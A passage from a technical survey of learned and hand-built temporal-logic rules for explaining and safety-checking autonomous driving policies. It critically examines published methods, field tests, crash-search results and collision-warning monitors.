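The rules come from scenes that an expert has labelled with the right behaviour. Suppose the rule set is empty and the expert supplies two scenes, one with an obstructed crosswalk ("decelerate to halt") and one with a clear crosswalk ("keep to the speed limit"). The program works as follows:

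1. It finds a scene with the wrong result. If no rule proposes the labelled behaviour there, it adds one with no conditions. After both scenes, it has "always decelerate to halt" and "always keep to the speed limit".
2. Halting is more conservative, so it now wins in both scenes and the clear crosswalk gets the wrong result. The program picks the halting rule and adds one condition, such as "the crosswalk is obstructed".
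3. It keeps the narrower rule if it still covers some scene, and otherwise remembers it as a failure.
4. It repeats these steps until every scene gets the right result.

The search always ends, but in the worst case it tries every combination of conditions. It can fail if someone supplies a faulty starting rule that it can't narrow further.

A rule can fit the scenes but rely on an irrelevant detail. If the scene with the obstructed crosswalk also contains a parked van, the program could add "there is a parked van" as the condition. To avoid this, when the car misbehaves, the expert compares the new scene with existing scenes that trigger the same rules and removes irrelevant details from the new scene before adding it to the collection. This takes skill, but it lets the expert correct a rule directly.

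Bouchard and colleagues collected 683 scenes in this way, which produced 330 manoeuvre rules and 16 parameter rules. That is about two scenes per manoeuvre rule, which means many rules are based on very few examples. Of the manoeuvre rules, 111 (a third) trigger an emergency stop, and 63 of these only check that the scene description is complete and consistent.

### The 110-kilometre field test

Bouchard and colleagues drove their car for 110 kilometres on public two-lane roads, where it crossed 324 intersections and made 84 unprotected left turns across oncoming traffic. It also passed parked vehicles by moving partly into the oncoming lane. The rule-based part of the software could make up to 300 decisions a second, while other parts typically ran 10 times a second.

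A safety driver took over 58 times, on average once every five and a half minutes or 1.9 kilometres. About 37 of these interventions happened in situations the system wasn't designed for, mostly because it couldn't detect animals, bicycles, three-wheelers or heavy vehicles.

The other 21 or so interventions came from the cautious rules. At some intersections, the tracking software couldn't determine whether another vehicle was parked or creeping forward. Under the rules, the car had to allow for the possibility that the other vehicle might have priority, so it waited indefinitely. If each of these interventions happened at a different intersection, the car got stuck at about 1 in 15 intersections. The uncertainty came from the perception software, but the car got stuck because it chose the most conservative manoeuvre in response.

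Bouchard and colleagues report 98 per cent autonomy, similar to the figure for NVIDIA's end-to-end neural network from 2016. The formula counts each intervention as six seconds of human driving, so 58 interventions in about 5.3 hours come to 348 seconds, or 1.8 per cent of the time. An intervention every minute would still give 90 per cent, so the figure overstates how well the system drove. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with NVIDIA's network isn't rigorous, because the two systems had different tasks and operating conditions. They claim that engineers can identify a logical error in the rules immediately and may be able to fix it.

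### Recording which requirement is at stake

A labelled scene records what the car should do but not why. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Driving System Rule Learning Using Expert-Defined Causality*, Bouchard (2026) has an expert start with requirements taken from a driving competition in the CARLA simulator. For each requirement, the expert anticipates how the car might violate it and writes a starting rule that names the cause and what the car should do instead. For example, a requirement not to hit pedestrians might lead to the rule "if a pedestrian is in the path, stop".

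When the simulated car violates a requirement, the program labels the scene using the matching starting rule and learns from the labeled scene. An engineer can therefore trace a learned rule back to a requirement and a failure that made the rule necessary. A seminar abstract from Waterloo's Cheriton School of Computer Science presents these failures as explanations of why a rule applies.

After learning, though, the cause the expert named may no longer fully explain the rule. Bouchard notes that the program may change a rule's conditions significantly, adding whatever seems to help the car meet its requirements. "Stop for a pedestrian in the path" could gain several conditions, and the expert's reason would then explain where the rule came from better than it explains when the rule applies. The method also depends on the expert to anticipate each kind of violation.

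In simulation, the learned rules met the requirements better than InterFuser, a neural driving system. The early tests assumed perfect perception. Later tests used InterFuser's computer vision and tracking, which makes the comparison fairer, and included two towns that weren't used in training. The official competition was no longer available, so Bouchard generated the routes himself. The tests measured success on the same requirements that guided the learning, so they don't measure anything those requirements leave out.

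### Which step the rules explain

When a program makes a driving decision by evaluating rules, those rules explain the decision faithfully because they produced it. Rules fitted to an already trained network need separate evidence that the network's decisions depend on what the rules mention. Rules that the program evaluates directly can still be poor ones, and they explain only the step they carry out.

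The rules in the Waterloo system start from a scene description, such as "crosswalk obstructed: true". They can't explain how the vision software reached that conclusion, or why it missed a cyclist. Any "at most" or "at least" comparison counts as false if the value is missing, so a rule to stop for a gap of at most 10 metres does nothing when the gap is unknown. The 63 checks on the scene description may guard against this. Bouchard and colleagues suggest removing the checks once the software is integrated, but sensors can also fail after that.

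The Purdue rules explain why the scorer ranked one candidate above another, but not why the proposer generated those candidates. This omission matters because raising the number of candidates from 3 to 15 improved the score from 0.81 to 0.92 with recorded road users, while switching from hand-written to learned rules gained only 0.02. If no candidate slows down beside a parked van, the scorer can't select that behaviour under any rules.

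Even within the scoring step, the printed rules may not exactly match the program's calculations. Xiong and colleagues say that the network assigns the scores. If it still uses weighted mixtures when driving, a choice that is 70 per cent "always" and 30 per cent "eventually" is printed as "always". Suppose a condition's value ranges from −0.3 to 0.9 during a plan. "Always" takes the lowest value and "eventually" the highest, so the mixture gives 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.06, a positive score even though the printed rule is false.

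Simplifying a formula can also change how plans rank, even though it doesn't change whether the formula is true. For example, the program shortens "A and (B or not B)" to "A" because the two mean the same. But if A has the value 0.8 and B has 0.1, the longer formula scores 0.1 and the shorter one 0.8. Since a scorer picks the plan with the highest score, this difference can change which plan it picks. The explanation would be exact if the scorer used the simplified formulas directly, and a test could show whether this reduces performance.

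### Rules that train a network

Several systems from 2026 use rules to train a network that then decides without them. For *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded how hand-written planners applied safety checks, compared options and chose a path. They turned each record into text and trained a vision-language model to produce the text and then the path. With three cameras, this reduced the model's average distance from the planner's path over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26, presumably in metres.

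Gao and colleagues argue that the reasoning is tied to the action by construction. That is true of the hand-written planner, whose recorded steps determined its path, but the trained model only imitates those steps and the path. It writes its reasoning before its path, so the reasoning can influence the path, but nothing ensures that the model carries out the checks it describes. Testing whether it does would require altering the text and seeing whether the path changes accordingly.

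*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner with added penalties for breaking six hand-written rules. On nuPlan's hard test set, the collision component of the score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 out of 100, and the overall score rose from 68.94 to 70.62. On the standard set, the overall score fell slightly because the car made less progress. A separate part of the network estimates how strongly each rule pushes against the current plan. This estimate doesn't affect the plan, so its accuracy has to be tested.

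Learned scorers can lose the guarantee in the same way. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) and *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describe networks that learn to predict the scores, such as safety or comfort, that a rule-based metric would give each plan. The scores have readable names, but the network may predict a good safety score for a plan that the metric would reject.

### Good drivers and typical drivers

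Xiong and colleagues treat the recorded human drives as correct, so a bad habit can become a rule if many drivers share it. It is hard to judge from benchmark scores how good those drivers were. Ye and colleagues list a score of 80.32 for replaying the human drives among reactive simulated cars and 82.70 for a learned planner. But a replayed driver can't respond when the simulated cars depart from the recording, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the humans drove worse. The Waterloo expert labels individual scenes instead, which avoids copying common bad habits but relies on one person's judgement.

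Thresholds taken from data have the same problem. *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose rules such as "if the gap is below the threshold, slow down", then sets many of the thresholds at a fixed number of standard deviations from the average. If gaps average 30 metres with a standard deviation of 10, a threshold 1.5 standard deviations below the average is 15 metres. In a city where drivers follow more closely, with an average gap of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 6, the threshold drops to 11 metres. It identifies gaps that are unusually small for that city, which aren't the same as dangerous gaps.

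### Conflicts and growing rule sets

When rules disagree, each system has its own way of deciding, and none is neutral. The Waterloo program takes the most conservative manoeuvre, which can leave a car stuck. Where the Purdue formula joins rules with "and", a plan's score is that of the rule it satisfies least, so one badly scaled condition can dominate. Cui and colleagues give safety rules priority over rules about efficiency. Among rules of equal priority, they combine the scores of those that recommend the same action:

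combined score = 1 − (1 − score of rule 1) × (1 − score of rule 2) × …

With this formula, three nearly identical rules for slowing down that score 0.3 each have a combined score of 0.66, which outweighs a single rule for speeding up that scores 0.6. The program merges exact duplicates, but near-duplicates can still skew the combined scores as the rule set grows. A neural network also supplies part of each rule's score, and a learned model of traffic compares the predicted results of the leading actions. A list of the rules that applied therefore doesn't fully explain the choice.

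The rule set grows while the simulated car drives. When no stored rule fits a scene well, the language model proposes a new one. The program predicts the next five steps and accepts the rule only if its conditions remain true throughout. Taken literally, this test is odd, because it would reject a rule to slow down when the gap is below 15 metres if slowing down restored the gap within those five steps.

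Over 1,000 simulated motorway drives, the set grew from 88 rules to 145. The share of decisions that needed the language model fell from 70 to 13 per cent. Collisions fell to 5.67 per cent of drives in deliberately difficult traffic, compared with 9.63 per cent with the original 88 rules frozen. The added rules evidently helped, and so did selecting the ones relevant to each scene. When the researchers applied all the rules at once, collisions rose to 8.12 per cent, still below the rate with the frozen set. In all these tests, the planner received clean measurements of the traffic. In a separate test with noisy measurements and missing frames, the rate rose to as much as 8.14 per cent.

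The 57 new rules were few enough for people to review, and an audit found 54 consistent with driving guidelines and 3 too specific. Checking how rules interact is much harder, since the 330 Waterloo manoeuvre rules form 54,285 pairs. An earlier thesis on that system, *Expert System and a Rule Set Development Method for Urban Behaviour Planning*, included a tool for examining a rule set's maintainability and speed. The 683 labelled scenes serve as a test after every repair, but they can expose a harmful conflict between two rules only if at least one scene triggers both.

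## Explaining a policy that has already been trained

Unlike the Purdue scorer and the Waterloo planner, most learned policies contain no rules that people can read. Researchers can explain such a policy without looking inside it, by recording what it does in many situations and fitting a rule to the recordings. This works for any kind of policy and doesn't change how the policy drives.

### One rule for a whole policy

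Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, summarise everything a policy does in one rule. For each policy, they recorded 500 runs, plus 500 runs of a program that moves at random. Their neural network, TLNet (not the same as TLINet), looks for a rule that the policy's runs satisfy and the random runs violate. The rule always has this form:

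eventually (conditions) and always (conditions)

The "eventually" part is meant to describe the policy's task, and the "always" part the constraints it respects. Both cover the whole run. The researchers list the possible conditions and their thresholds in advance, so the network only selects conditions, joins them with "and" or "or", and weights each one.

The weights express how important each condition is. For "A or B", the network calculates a weighted average of the two margins, r₁ and r₂, in which the higher margin counts for more:

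(w₁r₁e^(r₁/σ) + w₂r₂e^(r₂/σ)) / (w₁e^(r₁/σ) + w₂e^(r₂/σ))

Margins run from −1 to 1. The parameter σ, set to 0.5 in the experiments, controls how much more the higher margin counts. For "and", the lower margin counts more instead. "Always" and "eventually" apply the same two formulas across time steps, with equal weights.

Suppose A is true by a margin of 0.1 and B is false by 0.5. Ordinary STL gives "A or B" a robustness of 0.1, but here the result depends on the weights:

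| Weight of A | Weight of B | Robustness of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.15 |

In the second row, the network treats a true statement as false. TLINet's sparse softmax prevents this kind of error, but TLNet's formula doesn't. "Always" also becomes less strict. If a condition holds by the full margin of 1 for 180 steps and fails by 0.3 for the other 20, "always" still gets a positive score of 0.22. This may be why another method with the same formulas produced the rule "always, the block is at the target" for a robot that first has to push the block there. That rule is false for every successful run, but the method's accuracy was 97 per cent.

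### Making the rule short

TLNet shortens its rules in three ways. Before training, it drops a condition if the shares of runs in which it always, sometimes or never holds are about the same for the policy's runs as for the random ones. During training, it adds penalties for repeating a condition. After training, it repeatedly removes the smallest weight and retrains the rest. In one test, leaving out this last step reduced accuracy from 95 to 78 per cent.

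Yuasa and colleagues also propose three measures of an explanation's quality:

- Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of conditions, averaged over the two parts of the rule. A missing part counts as zero.
- Consistency compares ten training runs. For each part, it is the share of runs that produced the most common version, divided by the number of different versions. If seven runs agree and the other three produce a second version, the result is 0.7/2 = 0.35.
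- Strictness rises with each "and" and falls with each "or", because a rule with many alternatives is easy to satisfy.

By this definition, "eventually A and always (A or B)" has a conciseness of (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The published score for a rule of that form is 0.42, which would be the result if the count in each part were one too high. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than as absolute values. None of the measures tests whether a rule describes the policy correctly, so a program that produced the same wrong rule ten times would have perfect consistency.

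### Results from a game and two robots

The researchers tested TLNet on a capture-the-flag game, a robot arm that pushes a block, and a mobile robot that has to reach a goal while being chased. None of these involves road driving. The mobile robot's environment extends one called CarGoal, but it is an open area without lanes or traffic.

The table shows the most common rule that each method produced for the mobile robot:

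| Method | Most common rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TLNet | eventually reaches the goal, and always avoids the chaser | 97% |
| Adapted from Li and colleagues' 2022 network | eventually reaches the goal | 96% |
| STONE, another neural method | eventually reaches the goal | 96% |
| Bombara and Belta's decision tree | eventually reaches the goal, the chaser or a hazard | 98% |

With 200 test runs, a difference of one percentage point is two runs. The decision tree's rule has the highest accuracy, although a robot that ran into the chaser would satisfy it. A robot that moves at random seldom reaches anything, so reaching any object is enough to tell the two groups apart. TLNet's rule describes the task best, but the researchers could recognise this only because they had designed the task. For an unfamiliar policy, the accuracy figures would give no reason to prefer TLNet's rule.

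Random runs would be an even weaker comparison for a car. A car that steers at random leaves the road within seconds, so the rule "always stays on the road" would distinguish almost any policy from random driving, even though it includes nothing about pedestrians. Comparing the policy with a second one that is nearly as good would reveal more. Yuasa and colleagues tried using runs in which the policy took its least likely actions, but the results hardly changed.

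For the robot arm, TLNet left out the requirement not to touch an obstacle. The researchers suggest that such contacts were too rare in the data. But the decision tree's rule for the same task was only that the arm never touches the obstacle, and it was 99 per cent accurate. That would be possible only if almost all the random runs touched the obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation.

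The capture-the-flag game shows what weights can add. When the red opponent always went for the blue flag, TLNet learned this constraint for the blue player:

always (0.30 blue is at the red flag or 0.70 red is not at the blue flag)

When the opponent sometimes chased the blue player instead, the weights were 0.44 and 0.56. Yuasa and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from defence towards attack. This is plausible, but they don't report a separate measure of how much each policy defended its flag.

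An earlier method from the same group, presented in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2024), compares decisions more directly. It trains a new policy for each candidate rule and checks whether that policy chooses its actions the same way as the original. One of the tests was a car-parking task, which is closer to driving but still doesn't involve road traffic.

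### Explaining a single decision

A passenger may want to know why the car braked just now, which a summary of the whole policy doesn't answer. Chiu, Le Ny and David (2023), in *Temporal logic explanations for dynamic decision systems*, search for STL properties of the recent inputs that make the same decision very likely. They call such a property an anchor and judge it by two probabilities:

precision = P(same decision, given that the input satisfies the rule)

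coverage = P(the input satisfies the rule)

A program estimates a rule's precision and coverage by running the policy on random variations of the actual input. To count as an anchor, a rule must reach a set precision, such as 99 per cent. The best anchor is the one with the largest coverage, because it applies to the most situations.

Chiu (2022), in *Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems*, describes the search in detail. It starts with a rule that is always true and adds one clause at a time, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations before it commits to one. In each round, the program tests a promising rule on a batch of 256 variations. In the basic version, it picks the rule with the highest value of

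estimated precision + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of samples for this rule and N is the number for the shorter rule it extends. If N is 2,560, a rule with 90 per cent precision from 2,000 samples scores 0.99, and one with 85 per cent from 100 samples scores 1.25. The program therefore tests the second rule next, since it might turn out to be better. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the program commits to a clause and looks for another.

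One test used a simulated automatic gearbox that shifted from fourth gear to third as the driver overtook. The program looked at the preceding four seconds and built this explanation:

| Clause added | Precision |
|---|---|
| The throttle was more than 90% open one second earlier | 91.2% |
| The speed was always above 45 mph from four to two seconds earlier | 95.6% |
| The speed was below 65 mph at some moment from four to one seconds earlier | 99.99% |
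| (last clause loosened from 65 to 70 mph) | 99.4% |

Each clause agrees with the gearbox's actual shift schedule, which the program did not have. The gearbox would have shifted down to second gear below 45 mph and stayed in fourth above 70 mph. In another test, the program recovered the rules behind four of five alarms exactly and the fifth almost exactly, although the searches took between 22 minutes and 7 hours.

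The last test used a neural network that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another one. When the advice changed from a strong right turn to a weak one, the program's explanation was that the other aircraft had been behind and to the left at some moment from four to two seconds earlier, and more than 3,500 metres away at some moment from four to one seconds earlier. The estimated precision was 100 per cent. But the network receives only the current positions and its own previous advice. The explanation works because the earlier positions largely determine the current ones.

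Precision estimated from samples is also weaker than a proof. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that when ordinary anchors, without temporal logic, were formally checked on models of business processes, under 20 per cent of them guaranteed the model's output. Anchors are not meant to meet so strict a standard, but the result shows how far a high estimated precision can be from certainty.

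### The status of a rule at each moment

If people already have a list of rules, they may want to know which ones mattered at a particular moment. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, calculate this from a recorded plan or drive. Linear temporal logic resembles STL but uses labels such as "raining" instead of thresholds, and has no numbered time windows. At each step, a rule has a status:

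- active, if the recording obeys the rule, any triggering condition has occurred, and what happens next still matters to it
- satisfied, at the last step where it is active
- inactive, if the recording obeys the rule but the rule requires nothing at this step, because nothing has triggered it or because it is already complete
- violated, if the recording breaks the rule

For example, one rule forbids a muddy robot from going indoors until it has wiped itself clean. If the robot gets muddy at step 2 and wipes itself at step 5, the requirement is active from step 2 to step 5, satisfied at step 5, and inactive afterwards.

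Brindise and Langbort also invented three trips by a self-driving car, with 21 rules and 54 possible labels. In each trip, the car moves into the left lane and slows down. The rules satisfied around that moment suggest a different explanation each time:

| Trip | Triggering conditions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low fuel; a planned left turn near an intersection | turning left on the way to a filling station |
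| 2 | a merge to the left; a construction zone | merging for roadworks |
| 3 | too little distance to another vehicle | restoring a safe distance |

This reduces a long list of rules to the few that applied. But "satisfied" means only that the conditions and the required behaviour both occurred. The car could have slowed down for a reason that isn't among the 21 rules. A rule's status also depends on what happens later in the recording. If a drive ends in a collision at step 80, the rule "never collide" counts as violated from the first step. The method therefore suits a review after the drive better than a live display.

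### From matching behaviour to giving a reason

The case for treating a fitted rule as the policy's reason goes like this:

1. On the sampled drives, the rule matches what the policy does.
2. A rule that matches the policy so closely must mention what the policy responds to.
3. Therefore, the rule states why the policy acted.

Researchers can measure how far the first premise is true. The argument fails at the second premise, because two quantities can change together in the recordings while the policy responds to only one of them.

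Imagine a policy that brakes whenever the brake lights of the car ahead are on, and ignores the gap. In ordinary traffic, the lights come on when that car slows down, which is also when the gap shrinks. A program that has only distances to work with might learn "the car brakes when the gap is below 15 metres". TLNet would have the same restriction, since nearly all the conditions in its tests were distances. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 recorded moments, and what three different policies would do:

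| Brake lights | Gap | Recorded moments | Policy that uses the lights | Policy that uses the gap | Policy that uses either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 10 m | 490 | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| off | 30 m | 490 | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| on | 30 m | 10 | brakes | drives on | brakes |
| off | 10 m | 10 | drives on | brakes | brakes |

The gap rule correctly predicts what the brake-light policy does in 980 of the 1,000 moments. It is wrong in the last two rows. The bottom row is dangerous because the rule predicts braking when the car ahead has broken brake lights, but the policy drives on. Recording more of the same traffic wouldn't help, because the lights and the gap would still change together.

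### Changing the lights without changing the gap

An engineer can distinguish the three policies by intervening in a simulation. The engineer pauses it and makes four copies of the scene, one for each row of the table, keeping everything else the same. The policy then makes its next decision in each copy. Repeating this from many starting points shows how often changing the lights or the gap changes the decision.

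All four copies are necessary. Suppose the engineer starts with the lights on and a gap of 10 metres, then changes one at a time. The policy that brakes for either signal would brake every time, which would suggest that neither matters. Only the copy with the lights off and a gap of 30 metres shows that both do.

This test is harder to run if the policy also uses earlier camera images, because the engineer has to change the lights in those too. If the edited images look unnatural, the policy may react to that instead of to the changed lights. The test also covers only the factors that someone thinks to vary, and it doesn't show how the network processes them.

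Anchors already involve a form of intervention, because the program changes the input and runs the policy again. Whether this helps depends on how the program changes the input. If it varies how hard the driver ahead brakes, the lights and the gap still change together, and the rule about the gap keeps a high precision. If it varies the lights and the gap independently, with the lights on half the time, that rule's precision for "the car brakes" drops to 50 per cent, while the precision of a rule about the lights stays at 100 per cent. Chiu leaves the question of how this choice affects the explanations to future work.

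### What a behavioural summary is still good for

A rule can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the policy makes decisions. In traffic like that in the recordings, the rule about the gap would predict the brake-light policy's braking 98 per cent of the time, which may be all that another driver needs. The rule could also help an engineer with debugging, since a gap of 15 metres might show that the car brakes too late. But the engineer couldn't fix this by improving the gap sensor, because the policy doesn't use the gap.

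There is some evidence that people benefit from such summaries. In a user study for *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), explanations of how a group of agents would behave significantly improved people's performance and satisfaction. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) reports a pilot survey of 82 people, who preferred explanations of a policy to explanations of single actions. That preference doesn't show that the explanations helped them. Neither study tested STL rules for driving, and Yuasa and colleagues list user studies as future work.

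Predictions are also less reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* argues that even the most informative examples from training may reveal little about what a policy does elsewhere. Its method steers the policy into more varied situations and shows people what happens.

In some uses, why the policy acts as it does hardly matters. *Interpretable Policies from Formally-Specified Temporal Properties*, by DeCastro, Leung and colleagues, fits STL templates to a learned model of a human driver. The model's driving style depends on a set of numerical settings. An engineer describes a kind of driving that would be difficult for the car behind, and the program finds the settings that produce it. The engineer can then run the model with those settings to check whether it drives that way.

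## Rules as safety evidence: describing failures and warning of them

A rule fitted to a policy's behaviour can help people judge whether a car is safe enough for public roads, even though the rule may not capture why the policy acts as it does. Engineers set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Before the car is released, learned rules can describe the conditions under which it crashes in simulation. Once it is on the road, a monitor can check live measurements against rules and warn of a crash in advance.

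### Evolving a description of a crash

A program that searches for crashes in simulation usually returns a single failing run, recorded as a long list of numbers. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted a description that engineers could read and that covered many failing runs. Their program searches for an STL rule about disturbances, which are things that vary by chance, such as another driver's acceleration or sensor error. Ideally, every run that satisfies the rule ends in a collision, and the disturbances are as ordinary as possible.

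The search uses genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas through selection and random change:

1. The program builds 1,000 random formulas from the grammar of STL.
2. For each formula, it generates disturbances that satisfy the formula and simulates the drives. A drive scores the probability of its disturbances if the car collides, and zero otherwise. The formula's score is the average.
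3. It builds the next generation by copying good formulas, swapping parts between two formulas, or replacing part of a formula with a random one.
4. After 30 generations, it returns the formula with the best score.

Suppose one formula causes collisions in 9 out of 10 drives but needs disturbances with a probability of 0.001, and another causes collisions in 5 out of 10 drives with disturbances of probability 0.01. Their scores are 0.0009 and 0.005, so the program ranks the second higher.

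Few random drives would satisfy a strict formula, so in step 2 the program converts the formula into limits on the disturbances. For "always", it limits the disturbances at every time step in the window, while for "eventually" it picks one time step at random and limits only the disturbances there. All other disturbances follow the normal traffic model, which keeps the drives realistic.

### Turn signals and a steady pedestrian

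The car in these tests follows a standard car-following model. At intersections, it uses hand-written rules to predict what oncoming traffic will do from turn signals and right of way. In the main example, the car wants to turn left and should wait for an oncoming car travelling at 20 metres per second. The program found a rule that predicts a collision if the oncoming car toggles its turn signal at the first step. The test car then predicts that the oncoming car will turn, starts its own turn, and collides with the oncoming car, which drives straight on. Collisions occurred in 99.4 per cent of the drives that satisfied the rule.

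The table gives the other results. The baseline is importance sampling, which makes rare disturbances more frequent than in the traffic model.

| Scene | Learned condition | Collisions when it holds | Collisions with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, oncoming car at 10 m/s | The oncoming car accelerates hard in the first two steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, oncoming car at 29 m/s | In the first two steps, it toggles its signal or brakes hard | 16.4% | 0.18% |
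| Pedestrian crossing, small sensor errors | The pedestrian has one particular, very small acceleration throughout | 100% | 13% |
| Pedestrian crossing, larger sensor errors | The pedestrian has another particular acceleration, and the speed reading has a constant error | 100% | 8% |

The comparison overstates the learned rules' advantage because they come from a long search, while the other method does no searching. The search runs for 30 generations of 1,000 formulas, so it can test up to 30,000 formulas, each with its own batch of simulated drives. The rules are still useful after the search because an engineer can use them to generate as many similar crashes as needed.

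The turn-signal rule also points to a fault in the car, which relies on a signal even when the other driver shows no sign of slowing down. The rule for the fastest oncoming car is less helpful, because five out of six drives that satisfy it end safely. One reason may be that toggling the signal twice returns it to its original setting.

The first pedestrian rule sets the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 metres per second squared along the road and −0.026 across it. Over three seconds, that shifts the pedestrian by only about 15 centimetres, so the rule describes someone walking at an almost constant speed. The collision happens after three seconds, which is how long the car would take to cover the 35 metres to the crosswalk without braking. The failure therefore seems to come more from the car not slowing down than from anything unusual about the pedestrian. But the rule gives one exact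 value for each acceleration instead of a range, so we can't tell from it how many other ways of walking would be just as dangerous.

### What the collision rates leave out

The 99.4 per cent rate is the probability of a collision when the rule's conditions are met. A safety case also needs the probability that those conditions will occur. In the traffic model, a driver toggles the signal with a probability of 0.001 at each step, so this collision should happen in about 1 of every 1,000 such encounters. Hard acceleration in two consecutive steps has a probability of one in a million. The turn-signal fault is therefore about a thousand times more urgent, although the two collision rates are nearly equal.

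Both estimates depend on the assumed probability of 0.001. If 1 real driver in 100 approached an intersection with a misleading signal, the fault would cause ten times as many collisions. Unlike a description of the most likely crash, importance sampling can estimate the overall collision rate under the model by weighting its results.

A description detailed enough to reproduce a crash may not show how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes sufficient explanations, which list conditions that bring a failure about, from necessary explanations, which are suited to avoiding or repairing it. Toggling the signal at the first step is sufficient for the collision. But a driver whose signal was already on would presumably mislead the car in the same way, so a repair that only made the car ignore sudden signal changes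 would leave the fault in place. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of causal analysis to a simple collision-avoiding car controlled by a neural network.

### Predicting a violation from what the camera sees

A monitor has to work with the car's own sensors, although the safety property it protects may concern something they don't measure. Nesterini and colleagues tested two such cases in simulation:

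- In the following task, the car uses a camera to follow a black car through intersections. It must always stay between 5 and 15 metres behind. A dark box beside the road can confuse the vision software, so that the car steers towards the box.
- In the traffic-cone task, three cones in the left lane mark a broken-down car. The test car approaches in the middle lane and must move right, always keeping its distance from the cones above 0.75 metres.

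The simulator has the true distances and uses them to label each run as safe or unsafe. The learned rule can use only quantities available in the car, such as the number of black pixels in the camera image. The researchers remove the last 100 time steps of every recording before learning, so the rule has to predict violations from earlier data.

The user first defines a grammar of permitted formulas, which can exclude measurements that would make no sense to an engineer. The program picks a random template from this grammar, fills in its numbers, and then repeatedly replaces part of the formula. It always accepts a change that reduces the cost. If a change raises the cost, it accepts the change with probability

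exp(−increase in cost / temperature)

The program uses simulated annealing, in which the temperature falls during the search. An increase of 0.2 has an 82 per cent chance of acceptance at a temperature of 1, but only 14 per cent at 0.1. The program therefore explores widely at first and later makes smaller, safer changes. A formula can contain at most seven operators and comparisons.

### Keeping the rare unsafe runs from disappearing

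Only about 15 per cent of the following runs and 5 per cent of the traffic-cone runs were unsafe. A rule that never raises an alarm is therefore right in 85 or 95 per cent of cases. To make this rule unattractive, Nesterini and colleagues calculate a cost separately for missed violations and for false alarms, then add the two:

cost = share of the class misclassified + ½ × average size of the wrong margins + 2 if that share exceeds 70%

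Suppose 30 of 200 runs are unsafe. A rule that never raises an alarm makes 30 errors, but it misses all the unsafe runs, so its cost is at least 1 + 2 = 3. A second rule misses 6 unsafe runs and raises 34 false alarms among the 170 safe ones. It makes 40 errors but misclassifies only 20 per cent of each class. Its cost is 0.2 + 0.2, plus at most 1 for the margins, so it is at most 1.4. The second rule therefore has the lower cost, even though it makes more errors.

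The program learns ten formulas, each from a different batch of 200 runs, and combines them by robustness. Total robustness voting adds up the ten margins and predicts a safe run if the sum is positive. Largest robustness voting uses only the prediction of the formula with the largest margin, positive or negative. If three formulas had margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, a majority vote would predict a safe run, but both robustness methods would predict an unsafe one. The researchers rescale measurements to run from 0 to 1, as Wang and colleagues do, but a large margin is still not a measured probability that the prediction is right.

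The researchers trained on 2,000 runs of each task and tested on 400. The table gives averages over ten repetitions for their method. "Caught" is the share of unsafe runs that set off an alarm, and "real" is the share of alarms that came from unsafe runs.

| Method | Following: accuracy | Caught | Real | Cones: accuracy | Caught | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total robustness | 95% | 77% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 81% |
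| Largest robustness | 95% | 77% | 95% | 92% | 87% | 71% |
| Majority vote of ordinary decision trees | 83% | 0% | no alarms | 94% | 4% | 100% |
| STL decision tree | 83% | 0% | no alarms | 94% | 0% | no alarms |
| Search through STL formulas by size | 80% | 3% | 12% | 94% | 4% | 33% |

In the following task, the new monitors caught an average of 53 of the 69 unsafe test runs, while the best older method caught 2. In the traffic-cone task, the older methods had slightly higher accuracy, although they caught almost none of the unsafe runs.

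The averages also hide the fact that the search sometimes produced a much worse monitor. If a monitor catches 96 per cent of unsafe runs, 81 per cent of its alarms are real, and about 6 per cent of runs are unsafe, its accuracy should be about 98 per cent, but the average accuracy was 93 per cent. Learning ten formulas took 16 hours for the following task, but checking them while driving is quick.

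### Two rules that check only the last image

One of the learned rules for safe following is

eventually(321–end) always (black pixels < 37.6)

Nesterini and colleagues take this to mean that a safe car shouldn't get too close to any black object. For the cones, they simplify a learned rule to "always eventually, the second-largest detected object covers at least 373.9 pixels". An unsafe car probably violates this rule because its vision software hasn't yet recognised all three cones.

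On a recording that ends, both rules check only the last step, although they appear to describe a pattern over time. "Eventually always" holds whenever the condition is true at the last step, because no later steps remain for "always" to cover. "Always eventually" also depends only on the last step, because no later step can satisfy "eventually" once the recording reaches that point. The first rule also needs a recording longer than 321 steps. The last step here is 100 steps before the end of the run, because the researchers removed the rest.

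This matters on the road, where nobody knows that a crash is 100 steps away. A live monitor would have to treat every moment as if it were the last in the run. A run in which the black pixels rise above the limit and fall again counts as safe in the test, but it would set off a live monitor's alarm. In the test, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm per run, although the following runs averaged 1,748 steps.

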